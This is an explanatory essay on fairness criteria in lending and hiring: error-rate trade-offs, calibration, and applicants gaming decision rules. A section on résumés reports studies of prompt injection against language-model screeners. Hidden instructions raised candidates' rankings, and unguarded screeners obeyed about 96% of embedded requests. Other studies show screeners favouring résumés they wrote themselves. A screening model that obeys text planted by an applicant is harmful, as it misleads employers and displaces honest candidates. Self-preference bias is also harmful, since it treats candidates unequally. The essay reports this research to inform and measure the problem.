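Precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified. Lenders care about it because it determines how many of their loans go bad. Many people also think it should be the same in every group, so that an approval means the same thing whoever receives it.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The lender has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. The last column shows what would have to change in group B to make precision equal too.

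| | Group A | Group B | Group B with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified and accepted | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 80 | 140 | 40 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 63.2% | 85.7% |

Chouldechova links these quantities in one equation. With p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision,

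FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group B to reach a precision of 85.7%, its FPR must be 0.3/0.7 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 5.7%. Two groups cannot have the same precision, TPR and FPR if their base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Equal opportunity does not require equal FPRs, so it is compatible with equal precision, as Garg and colleagues point out.

The lender can't simply choose an FPR of 5.7%, because accepting 80% of group B's good payers and so few of its defaulters would require a score that predicts much better for group B than for group A. If the score predicts equally well for both groups, the only way to equalise precision at this TPR is to accept 280 of group A's defaulters instead of 80, which lowers group A's precision to 63.2% as well.

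Chouldechova's result explained a public dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. It could have flagged defendants who did not reoffend at the same rate in both groups only if it had flagged white reoffenders about 1.6 times as often as black ones.

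*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores rather than decisions. It considers three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds.

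The proof is short in a version that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give in geometric form. In a calibrated score, a group's average equals its base rate p. If q is the average score of the qualified and u that of the unqualified, then p = pq + (1 − p)u, which rearranges to

1 − q = ((1 − p)/p) × u.

If the base rate is 60%, 1 − q is two-thirds of u. If the base rate is 30%, 1 − q is seven-thirds of u. Both equations can hold for the same q and u only if u is 0 and q is 1, which is perfect prediction.

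Equal opportunity's counterpart here is an equal q alone, which is often possible but can require much worse predictions for one group. Suppose q is 0.80 in group A and 0.65 in group B. If the lender can't improve its predictions for group B, it has to make group A's worse. Pleiss and colleagues show that the best it can do is replace the scores of randomly chosen people with the group average, in this case for three-quarters of group A. They expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care or criminal justice.

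Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoided part of the conflict by requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the decisions. In the table's first two columns, the lender could give everyone it accepts a score equal to their group's precision, which is 0.857 in group A and 0.632 in group B. It could give everyone it rejects a score equal to the share of their group's rejected applicants who are qualified, which is 0.273 in group A and 0.097 in group B. These scores are calibrated, and a common cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the original decisions, so even equalised odds can coexist with calibration.

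Precision is still unequal. The method also fails for a lender that requires an 82% chance of repayment, because nobody in group B would qualify. More informative data would widen the range of cutoffs that work. The common cutoff is also less neutral than it looks, since the scores depend on the applicant's group.

Mathematics alone can't determine which property matters more. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that equal precision tends to matter more to the decision maker and equal error rates more to applicants. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical condition that fairness requires, because without it the same score means different things for different groups. Hu replied in 2025, according to a summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a score calibrated for men and women, or for black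 and white people, will not be calibrated for every other group the people it scores belong to unless its predictions are perfect. Calibration therefore has much the same problem with subgroups as equal opportunity does.

### How risk is spread within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main objection would apply even if the labels were accurate and nobody cared about precision. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying and accepts anyone above 50%. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In both groups, the lender rejects 40 applicants who have a 40% chance of repaying. It accepts the other 60, who have a 90% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

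In group A, 54 of the 70 people who would repay get a loan, a TPR of 0.77. In group B, 36 of 52 do, a TPR of 0.69. The lender has applied the same standard to everyone and accepted the same number from each group. The TPRs differ only because the people it accepts in group A are more likely to repay. To close the gap, the lender would have to reject some applicants in group A with a 90% chance of repaying or accept some in group B with a 40% chance.

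Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal standards show up at the margin, among people a decision maker only just accepts or rejects, but error rates average over everyone. If the groups contain different mixes of safe and risky people, their error rates will usually differ under any common threshold.

In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone whose risk is at least 25%. Among policies that give harmless defendants the same chance of release in both groups, the best would then use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (They give these two figures the other way round, but they also say that white defendants would face the stricter rule, which fits only the order here.) Courts would detain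 some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some black defendants whose risk is above it. The victims of any violence would come mostly from black communities, so both groups could end up worse off.

Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose courts release 60 of 100 harmless black defendants. Prosecutors then start charging minor drug offences, which brings in 50 more harmless black defendants, and courts release them all. The TPR rises from 0.60 to 0.73, although the policy has only added arrests.

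These examples make it hard to treat a gap in TPRs as proof of discrimination. But they depend on the assumption that the risk estimates can't be improved. A 60% chance of repaying is an average over people who look the same in the lender's records, and better records might separate those who would repay from those who wouldn't. In simulations, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that its measure of infra-marginality stayed close to the classifier's error rate, which suggests the problem shrinks as predictions improve.

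Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a case in which a common threshold hides discrimination. A bank judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Black applicants live mostly in areas with high default rates, so the bank rejects nearly all of them, including many who would repay. Its scores are calibrated and it applies the same threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel condemn the bank for ignoring information it could have used, but an outsider who sees only scores and outcomes may not know what it ignored. A very low TPR for black applicants would at least give the outsider a reason to investigate what information the bank used.

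The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a condition from the philosophers Lazar and Stone. They consider it unfair for a model to predict worse for a disadvantaged group when its makers could fix this at a reasonable cost in accuracy for everyone else. This condition gives no reason to make predictions worse for one group just to match another, the result Corbett-Davies and Goel fear.

### Two explanations for the same statistics

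Investigating a gap requires more than the data that revealed it. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary situations that have the same joint distribution of repayment, group membership and scores. In both, the groups are equally large, and about 88% of group A and 12% of group B would repay.

In one situation, the lender has each applicant's financial record, which is related to group membership only through repayment. It also knows something that reveals the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. Because group A repays more often, the most accurate score adds a point to each group A applicant's record and subtracts a point from each group B applicant's record, which looks like profiling. The adjustment that satisfies equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity, removes these points and leaves the financial record.

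In the other situation, repayment depends only on wealth, and group A is richer. The most accurate score is wealth alone. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender must subtract a point from everyone in group A and add one for everyone in group B. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action.

If the lender accepts everyone with at least an even chance of repaying, the TPR is about 0.98 for group A and 0.50 for group B in both situations. Any test that uses only scores, outcomes and groups, including demographic parity, calibration and equal opportunity, must give the same result for both. An investigator with access to the underlying features still can't tell the situations apart without knowing what the features mean or how they cause repayment. Hardt and colleagues conclude that their criterion can reveal possible problems but cannot prove that a rule is fair or unfair.

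The two situations also call for different remedies. If the lender is profiling, it can stop using language. If the groups differ in wealth, adjusting the score compensates for an inequality the lender did not create, and whether the lender should do this is a moral question.

### What philosophers mean by equality of opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders philosophical views of the subject by how many obstacles each counts as unfair. Formal views require that no one be legally barred from a position, and fuller versions also rule out discrimination by race or sex. Meritocratic views add that the best-qualified candidate should get the position. Substantive views also object to the social disadvantages that leave some people less qualified.

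The economist John Roemer holds one of the most demanding views of equal opportunity. In *Equality of Opportunity*, he and Trannoy say that opportunities are equal when policies compensate people for disadvantageous circumstances, so that outcomes depend only on factors people can be held responsible for.

The statistical criterion matches none of these views exactly. Someone with a formal view would normally object to separate thresholds because they treat applicants differently by group. A meritocrat would object that they can favour a group B applicant over a group A applicant who is more likely to repay. The criterion also takes base rates as given. In the example with base rates of 60% and 30%, equal opportunity holds when the lender gives loans to 480 good payers in group A and 240 in group B. But if fewer people in group B are good payers because they inherited less or went to worse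 schools, the opportunities are still unequal on a substantive view.

The criterion still limits how institutions select people: group membership should not affect a qualified person's chance of success. It would come close to Roemer's condition if people were fully responsible for whether they are qualified, because the lender would then treat people who made the same responsible choices alike, whatever group they were born into. But repayment also depends on family wealth, health and luck, and a borrower who defaults after losing a job counts as unqualified however responsibly they behaved.

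The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that a university may choose the best-qualified applicants only if all of them had relevantly equal opportunities to become qualified. On that view, a lender or university with exactly equal true-positive rates could still be selecting unfairly, because its applicants' chances to become qualified may have been unequal since childhood.

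## Evidence that applicants game decision rules, and who can afford to

How much gaming upsets equal true-positive rates depends partly on how many applicants do it and whether it is easier for one group than the other. Researchers have good evidence that people game decision rules in hiring and in lending by phone, but they know less about which groups can do it most easily, because the studies that measure gaming best compare individuals or careers rather than races, sexes or income groups.

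### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants add text to their résumés that screening software reads but a recruiter wouldn't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 83,000 came from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and the other 113,000 from employers' applicant-tracking systems between 2019 and 2025. A program picked out text that software could extract but a reader probably couldn't see, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had meant to influence the screening.

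The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. To find out how often it was wrong, Zhang and colleagues ran a second detector on 62,029 of the résumés and inspected samples by hand. They estimate that 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases. The false alarms were mostly watermarks, decorative text and similar formatting. If that rate holds for both sets of résumés, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés, or 0.9% of the total, were real cases.

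Some résumés with hidden text may also have gone undetected. Zhang and colleagues found none in a sample of 100 that both detectors had cleared, but with a sample that size, up to about 3% of cleared résumés could still contain hidden text. They call 1% a conservative lower bound, but this ignores the false alarms. The true rate could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only professional details, such as skills or experience. By the paper's percentages, about 140 résumés, or 7 in every 10,000, contained hidden instructions for the screening software. Applicants were also hiding text before employers began to screen with language models, presumably to get past keyword searches. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67%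 in the second half of 2025.

Hidden text is gaming because it changes what the software reads without changing the applicant's abilities. It costs almost nothing, so differences in its use probably reflect knowledge, willingness and desperation more than money. In the matching data, Zhang and colleagues flagged 1.26% of applicants with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's degree. The rate was 1.29% in Asia and 1.01% in North America. Applicants at entry level and at executive level had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. These gaps are small. The study did not compare applicants by race, sex or income, and it had no data on who got an interview.

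Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested whether such text works. They asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Then they added a short piece of self-promotion, with no new qualifications, to one or more of the résumés and compared the rankings. They tried a milder and a more forceful version of the text on both models.

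When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one used the text, that candidate rose about four places under DeepSeek-V3.2 with either version. Under GPT-4o-mini, the candidate rose 2.4 places with the forceful version and 0.6 with the milder one. The gains shrank as more candidates used the text, and were close to zero once about eight in ten did. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because when all ten use the text, their average rank can't change.

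Hidden text is still rare enough for the early gains to matter. If 1% of applicants use it and they are spread evenly, a user in a pool of ten has a 91% chance of being the only one.

In a second set of pools, each pool had five candidates with ten years of experience and five with only five years, the minimum for the job. Baxi and colleagues report that weaker candidates could occasionally outrank stronger ones. This seems to understate the effect of the forceful text on DeepSeek-V3.2, where a weaker candidate who used it rose by 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates in the pool were equally weak, so a rise of that size meant passing stronger candidates too. The average rise was smaller on GPT-4o-mini, at 2.6 places.

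How an employer sets up an AI résumé screener may matter more than which model it uses. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Without safeguards, the screeners complied with about 96% of the requests the researchers had embedded in the résumés. Compliance fell below 6% when the system clearly separated the applicant's text from the employer's instructions and stated who had the authority to change the rules. Applicants usually can't tell which kind of system will read their résumés.

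Hiring also differs from the lender example in that gaming does more harm to other applicants. A lender with a fixed threshold can accept everyone who reaches it, but an employer with five interviews to offer has to drop somebody whenever a candidate gets onto the list by gaming. An honest applicant can therefore lose a place even though their own score hasn't changed.

### Résumés that language models write

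Far more applicants openly use a language model to write or polish their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common. When the same models screened the résumés, most tended to choose their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

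Xu and colleagues simulated hiring for 24 occupations and found that candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used to screen them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. They reduced the model's bias toward its own writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling it to ignore who wrote a résumé or by letting smaller models vote alongside it.

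An applicant's choice of AI tool can also matter. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred résumés it had written to those written by Llama 3.3, whereas GPT-4o had no consistent preference between its own work and that of other models. These models are now old, but the problem persists. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for cover letters, regardless of the candidate's quality. Each model in that experiment wrote from a CV and a job description and was told to leave out anything it was unsure of.

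Xu and colleagues argue that screeners with this bias reward people who have access to the right technology. That is plausible, but they didn't measure who has access. The cover-letter experiment also couldn't reveal a difference between men and women, because every letter ended with the same gender-neutral name.

Better data on access come from Freelancer, an online marketplace for short-term work, which introduced a tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) covers 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. For each application, the data include whether the worker could use the tool, whether they did, and whether the employer hired them. Researchers can therefore distinguish workers who couldn't use the tool from those who chose not to, which they couldn't do by counting polished résumés. To measure a gap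 between groups, they would also need to know the workers' income, sex or first language.

Whether polishing a letter counts as gaming depends on what the employer wants to learn from it. If the letter is supposed to show that the applicant writes well, having a machine write it is gaming. If the employer wants to know about programming, a writing tool may help a good programmer with poor English describe skills that a screener would otherwise miss. The applicant is no more qualified, but the decision is more likely to be right. A cheap writing tool could therefore help a disadvantaged group more than an advantaged one, if members of the disadvantaged group can get it and know how to use it.

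Some edits change the result for no good reason. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four models ranked résumés by how closely they matched a job posting. When the researchers changed only the first name on a résumé to suggest a different race or sex, nearly half of the résumés in the top five dropped out of it. Typing errors and lost line breaks sometimes moved the rankings about as much as the name changes. The researchers made these edits, not job applicants, so the study doesn't show gaming. But when a screener is this erratic, an applicant who can try many versions has a better chance of finding one that ranks well.

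### Tests, credit scores and benefit claims

Students who retake a test exploit luck in the same way. Suppose chance shifts a student's score with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a college counts only the best result. A student who learns nothing between sittings can expect a best score about 17 points above their true level after two attempts and 25 points above it after three. Those who can't pay for another sitting, or can't take the day off work, get only one attempt. Students may also learn from practice, so a retake can combine gaming with improvement.

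Hu and colleagues note that courses for the SAT, an American college admissions test, teach subject knowledge as well as tricks that exploit the question format. Their model nevertheless treats preparation as pure gaming that leaves a student no readier for college. They assume higher costs in group B because, they say, access to preparation tends to follow income and race, but they did not measure the difference.

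Hu and colleagues' other example is opening new lines of credit. Many credit scores depend partly on the share of available credit a person uses. A borrower who owes 1,000 dollars on a card with a 2,000-dollar limit is using 50% of it. If the borrower opens a second card with the same limit and leaves it empty, the share falls to 25%, though their debts and income are the same. This is gaming unless the extra credit changes how the borrower manages money, which could make default more or less likely. People with good credit can do this more easily because lenders are more willing to give them a second card. The example is illustrative, and the paper does not estimate how many borrowers do this or how much their scores change.

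Applicants for government benefits, by contrast, gain by looking poorer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a study by Banerjee and others in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions caused people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem less wealthy. It also cites research on a Colombian programme whose eligibility rule became known to local officials. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the country's health and social security budget. Both cases are gaming, because people were made to look poorer without becoming poorer. The census case also reverses the usual assumption about who benefits, because only a household that owns a television can hide it.

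### What gaming cost people in Kenya

Unlike these cases, a field experiment in Nairobi estimated the cost of gaming, using 1,557 smartphone owners and an app that imitated digital credit. Digital lenders use machine learning to score people on how they use their phones, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites signs that borrowers already respond to these scores. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of a bigger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile money accounts. Saving for that reason may be partly improvement rather than gaming, because people with savings are better able to repay.

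The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid people according to their phone use. In some weeks participants earned the same amount whatever they did, which showed their normal behavior. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one activity, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers could then see how much people changed each activity for a given payment.

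Their model says that changing an activity by d units costs a person

c d² / (2γ) cents,

where c is high for activities that are hard to change and γ is high for people who find gaming easy. A person who earns β cents for each unit will keep going until another unit costs more than it pays, which happens at d = γβ/c.

The estimated cost parameter c was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. If paid 1 cent for each text or call, a person with γ = 1 would send about 29 extra texts a week but make only 2 extra calls. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the costs of 64 activities in their online appendix, and these vary widely. Receiving more calls was harder than making more, since it takes somebody else's cooperation, and people could hardly change the average length of their calls.

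Gaming ability also varied between people, and the person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behavior as the person at the 10th. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, someone who finds gaming twice as easy can move about 1.4 times as far on the same budget, or 14 points instead of 10 in the lender example. Doubling a person's budget would have the same effect.

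In the main estimates, the only difference between groups was by technical skill. People who described their skills as advanced found gaming 9% easier, which would add less than half a point to a 10-point move. Even this small gap is uncertain. The researchers chose technical skill because it explained the most variation in a preliminary analysis, and picking the strongest of several candidates tends to exaggerate its effect. When they re-estimated the model with one randomly chosen week per person, the average result was in the opposite direction, and results varied very widely between draws.

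The experiment may still understate how much people differ in their ability to game a rule in the real world. Everyone in it owned a smartphone and could travel to the research centre. Björkegren and colleagues also used focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each activity, and discussed these methods with every participant. Outside an experiment, only some people would have friends who could tell them about such methods.

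Knowing the rule helped participants game it. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use made them look like high earners, or like some other type of person. Some participants saw only the target, and others saw the whole formula. Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the formula made a standard rule's predictions 23% worse, but made those of a rule that allowed for the cost of gaming only 9% worse. Participants who saw only the target seemed, if anything, to move in the wrong direction, sending more texts even though high earners send fewer, but the estimates are noisy.

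This was gaming by design, since making more calls for a week doesn't make someone a high earner. It shows what people can do when invited and paid to game a rule, but not how many would do so unprompted. The phone data also predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining only about 3% of its variation.

### Which inputs are measured and which are assumed

A modeller needs several inputs for both groups to predict how gaming will change each group's true-positive rate. The evidence covers some of these inputs much better than others.

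| Input | Overall level | Difference between groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scores and true outcomes | Measured, for example in the American credit data from 2003 | Measured by race in the same data |
| How many people game | Measured for hidden text in résumés by Zhang and colleagues | Measured by education, seniority and region, but not by race, sex or income |
| Cost of changing a feature | Measured for phone use by Björkegren and colleagues; assumed for test and credit scores | Measured, imprecisely, for technical skill; otherwise assumed |
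| What acceptance is worth, or what people can spend | Set by the researchers in Kenya; assumed in the models | Assumed |
| Knowledge of the rule | Varied by the researchers in Kenya; the standard model assumes that everyone knows it | Usually assumed equal |
| Whether the true outcome changes | Fixed by design in Kenya; uncertain for test preparation and saving | Assumed |

The most important assumption is that gaming is harder for group B. This is easy to believe when gaming takes money, as with test courses, but less obvious when it takes time, because people with low earnings may lose less income by spending an afternoon on it. The same loan may also matter more to a poor applicant than to a rich one. If group B values acceptance more, its members might be willing to spend more on gaming, as long as they have the money.

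Asking people what gaming would cost them is a poor substitute for an experiment. In the Kenyan survey that Björkegren and colleagues used as a check, the answers implied that making an extra call was only 1.4 times as costly as sending an extra text. The experiment put the ratio at about 14. In the 2020 version of the study, 177 people with various kinds of expertise did better. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, although they underestimated those costs. An institution could use such estimates to identify which features are easiest to game, but they would be unreliable for calculating how much further group A can move than group B.

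## How gaming changes true-positive rates when the rule stays fixed

Nobody has good measurements of how much further group A can move than group B, but the effect of any given difference is easy to work out. Take a naive lender that has equalised the true-positive rates on old records, published its thresholds and left them alone. Let t_g be the threshold for group g, m_g the most points its members can add by gaming, and S an applicant's honest score. The effective threshold is t_g − m_g, so the group's TPR after gaming is

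TPR_g = Pr(S ≥ t_g − m_g | Y = 1, G = g).

Setting m_g to zero gives the true-positive rate before gaming. Gaming raises this rate by the share of the group's qualified members whose honest scores lie between t_g − m_g and t_g, who miss the threshold but can reach it by gaming. The rate therefore rises more if the group's members can raise their scores further, or if more of its qualified members are just below the threshold.

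The formula also covers many rules that don't use a single score. Milli and colleagues allow any classifier, but assume that changes are harder to make the more they raise an applicant's apparent chance of being qualified. Applicants then aim for the least impressive features that the classifier accepts, because anything better is harder to reach. Everyone who can reach that point gets in, so the classifier has the same effect as a threshold on the chance of being qualified.

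### Two groups with equal rates before gaming

Suppose the honest scores of qualified applicants are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 in group A and 50 in group B and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The lender sets each group's threshold at the mean for its qualified applicants, 60 for group A and 50 for group B, so both true-positive rates are 50%.

A loan is again worth 500 dollars to every applicant. As in the model by Hu and colleagues, gaming is harder for group B. An extra point costs 50 dollars in group A and 100 dollars in group B, so members of A can add 10 points and members of B only 5. The effective threshold for group A falls to 50, one standard deviation below the mean, and the group's TPR rises to 84.1%. The effective threshold for group B falls to 45, half a standard deviation below the mean, and its TPR rises to 69.1%.

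Qualified applicants in both groups are more likely to be approved than before, but their approval rates now differ by 15 percentage points. The lender turns away 31% of qualified applicants in group B and 16% in group A.

| | Points added (A, B) | Standard deviation (A, B) | TPR (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaming | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 50%, 50% |
| Gaming is easier for A | 10, 5 | 10, 10 | 84.1%, 69.1% |
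| Equal access to gaming | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 84.1%, 84.1% |
| Equal access, wider spread in B | 10, 10 | 10, 20 | 84.1%, 69.1% |

If everyone can add 10 points, the two groups' true-positive rates stay equal, but only because their scores have the same spread. If group B's standard deviation is 20 instead, a threshold of 50 still gives it a true-positive rate of 50% on the old records, but adding 10 points lets in fewer of its qualified members because they are spread more thinly around the threshold. Group B's true-positive rate is then the same as if its scores had the original spread and its members could add only 5 points.

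With normal scores, the general formula is

TPR_g = Φ((μ_g + m_g − t_g) / σ_g),

where μ_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation for the group's qualified members, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal population that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If the two rates match before gaming, they match afterwards only if m_A/σ_A equals m_B/σ_B. So members of group B would need 20 points in the last row to keep up. A narrow spread helps a group instead: with a standard deviation of 5, group B would overtake group A and reach 97.7%.

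A lender could detect this problem before publishing anything by lowering both thresholds by 10 points on the old records and checking whether the TPRs still match. This test accounts for differences in the scores, but it doesn't show whether one group will find gaming easier.

### How large the gap becomes

The size of the gap depends on how strict the rule is. Suppose again that group A can add 10 points to their scores and group B can add 5, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If a lender accepts 90% of good payers before gaming, few are left below the bar, so gaming opens a gap of only 2.6 percentage points. If it accepts 10%, the gap is 17.2 percentage points. The gap is largest, at almost 20 percentage points, when the lender accepts about 23% before gaming.

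As applicants game more, the gap in true-positive rates can grow and then shrink. In this example, the thresholds stay at 60 and 50, and group A can always add twice as many points as group B. The gap is 3.9 percentage points when the groups can add 2 and 1 points, peaks at about 16 when they can add 14 and 7, and shrinks to 2.3 when they can add 40 and 20, because nearly every qualified applicant in both groups can then reach the threshold.

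In *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in simulations on standard data sets that gave everyone the same gaming budget. In many cases the gap between the groups grew at first as the budget rose, and in every case it eventually disappeared. This is little help to a lender, because with a large enough budget every applicant is approved, including those who will default.

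All these figures assume that everyone who can benefit from gaming does so. Suppose members of both groups could add 10 points to their scores, but only 60% of group A and 30% of group B know how, at every score level. The TPRs would then be 70.5% for group A and 60.2% for group B. Unequal knowledge can therefore break equal opportunity even if gaming takes the same effort for everyone who knows how.

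Evidence on real gaming suggests that some of these effects could be small. In the Nairobi experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, people with advanced technical skills found gaming 9% easier than others. That advantage would open a gap of about 2 points in this example, or about 1 point if the effort required rose with the square of the move, as the experiment's model assumes. If only 1% of applicants game, roughly the share that Zhang and colleagues found hiding text in résumés, a 10-point boost for each of them would raise a group's TPR by about a third of a percentage point. A 15-point gap requires either that gaming be common and one group have a large advantage at it, or that the groups' scores have very different spreads.

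### Unqualified applicants who game

In the same example, unqualified applicants have honest scores that average 40 in group A and 30 in group B, again with a standard deviation of 10. Before gaming, the thresholds of 60 for A and 50 for B are both two standard deviations above these averages, so the FPR is 2.3% in each group. When applicants in A can add 10 points and those in B can add 5, the FPR rises to 15.9% in A and 6.7% in B.

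Equal opportunity does not measure this difference, although people who would default are now more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A.

The lender would still notice the defaults. If half the applicants in each group are qualified, 4.4% of borrowers in each group default before gaming. After gaming, 15.9% of borrowers in group A and 8.8% in group B default. Group B's borrowers look safer because fewer of its unqualified members could game the rule. The same obstacle keeps some of its qualified members from getting loans, so the lender never sees that they would have repaid.

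In some models, gaming doesn't change the TPR. Hu and colleagues assume that an applicant's features determine exactly whether they are qualified. If the true cut-off is the same for both groups, a naive institution that uses it as its threshold accepts every qualified person even without gaming, so gaming can only let in unqualified people. The TPRs change in the lender example because the score is imperfect and some good payers score below the threshold.

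Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) point out in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* that some earlier models assume only unqualified people respond to the rule. Under that assumption, both TPRs in the example would stay at 50% while the FPRs rose to 15.9% and 6.7%. Equal opportunity would hold until the institution raised the thresholds in response to its losses. The assumption seems too strong for lending, since a good payer with a score of 55 has as much reason as a bad payer to open another credit card.

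### Intended and realised rates

A naive lender can honestly report equal true-positive rates of 50% when the real rates are 84.1% and 69.1%. Its calculation is correct for the old records, but those records no longer describe the people who apply.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show the same mismatch in simulations based on the American credit scores from 2003. The share of qualified people ranges from 34% to 80% across the four racial groups in the data. Gaming has the same cost and the same chance of success in every group, and the lender may set a separate threshold for each. The score gain from gaming is random, so people try it only if the extra chance of acceptance is worth more to them than the cost, and some who try still fall short of the threshold.

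In one version, improving is so difficult that applicants who respond to the rule do so only by gaming it. The naive lender appears to satisfy equal opportunity when Alhanouti and Naghizadeh calculate true-positive rates from the original scores, but violates it when they use the scores after gaming. Since every group has equal access to gaming, the violation comes from differences in the groups' original scores and in the thresholds set for them.

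The lender also misses its target in a version where people are able to improve their qualifications. Improvement changes who counts as qualified, so rates from the old records are based on outdated scores and the wrong set of qualified people.

The simulations probably exaggerate how much people can raise their scores. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that gaming tactics, such as paying to be added to someone else's credit account, raise a score by an average of 7 to 45 points. Their main simulation uses gains of 7% to 45% of the score range, but on a scale from 300 to 850, 45 points is only about 8% of the range. The gaming-only version uses even larger gains, of 35% to 70%. These results are good evidence that equal true-positive rates on old data can be misleading, but they are little help in estimating the size of the gap in real lending.

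### What the lender can observe after gaming

To find the realised rates, the lender needs to know how many good payers it rejected. Suppose each group has 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified applicants. After gaming, the lender accepts 841 good payers from group A and 691 from group B, and learns in time that they repay. It never learns that the 159 and 309 good payers it rejected would have repaid too. If it calculates the TPR from its own borrowers, it gets 841 out of 841 and 691 out of 691, so both rates come out at 100% and the gap at zero.

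Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the TPR gap among accepted people is zero under any rule, however large the true gap is. "Selective labels" means that the decision determines whose outcomes the institution sees.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that uses credit scores from 1 to 10, where a borrower's score rises by one after repaying and falls by one after defaulting. Three algorithms designed to keep the TPR gap within 5 points had average gaps of 30, 37 and 41 points when given only borrowers' outcomes. An algorithm that maximised profit had a gap of 38 points. One of the three fairness-limited algorithms met the 5-point limit when given everyone's outcomes. Nobody games the rule in this simulation, so a lender can be badly wrong about its TPRs even when applicants are honest.

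Lenders often try to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice known as "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, including extrapolation from the people who did get loans. The measured rate then becomes

measured TPR = true TPR × (actual number qualified / estimated number qualified).

This is a simple form of a result by Valdrighi and colleagues. If the lender correctly estimates that it rejected 159 good payers in group A but estimates 131 in group B when the true number is 309, it calculates a TPR of 84.1% for both groups and misses the 15-point gap between them. An error in the other direction would make the gap look larger than it is.

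In the standard model, gaming doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate. Applicants who can't reach the threshold don't spend money trying, so rejected applicants have unaltered scores, and what the lender knows about such scores still applies to them. In practice, some people try and fail, which mixes raised scores with unaltered ones. A lender that retrains its model on recent borrowers also learns from people who raised their scores to the threshold, and may apply what it learns to rejected applicants who never raised theirs.

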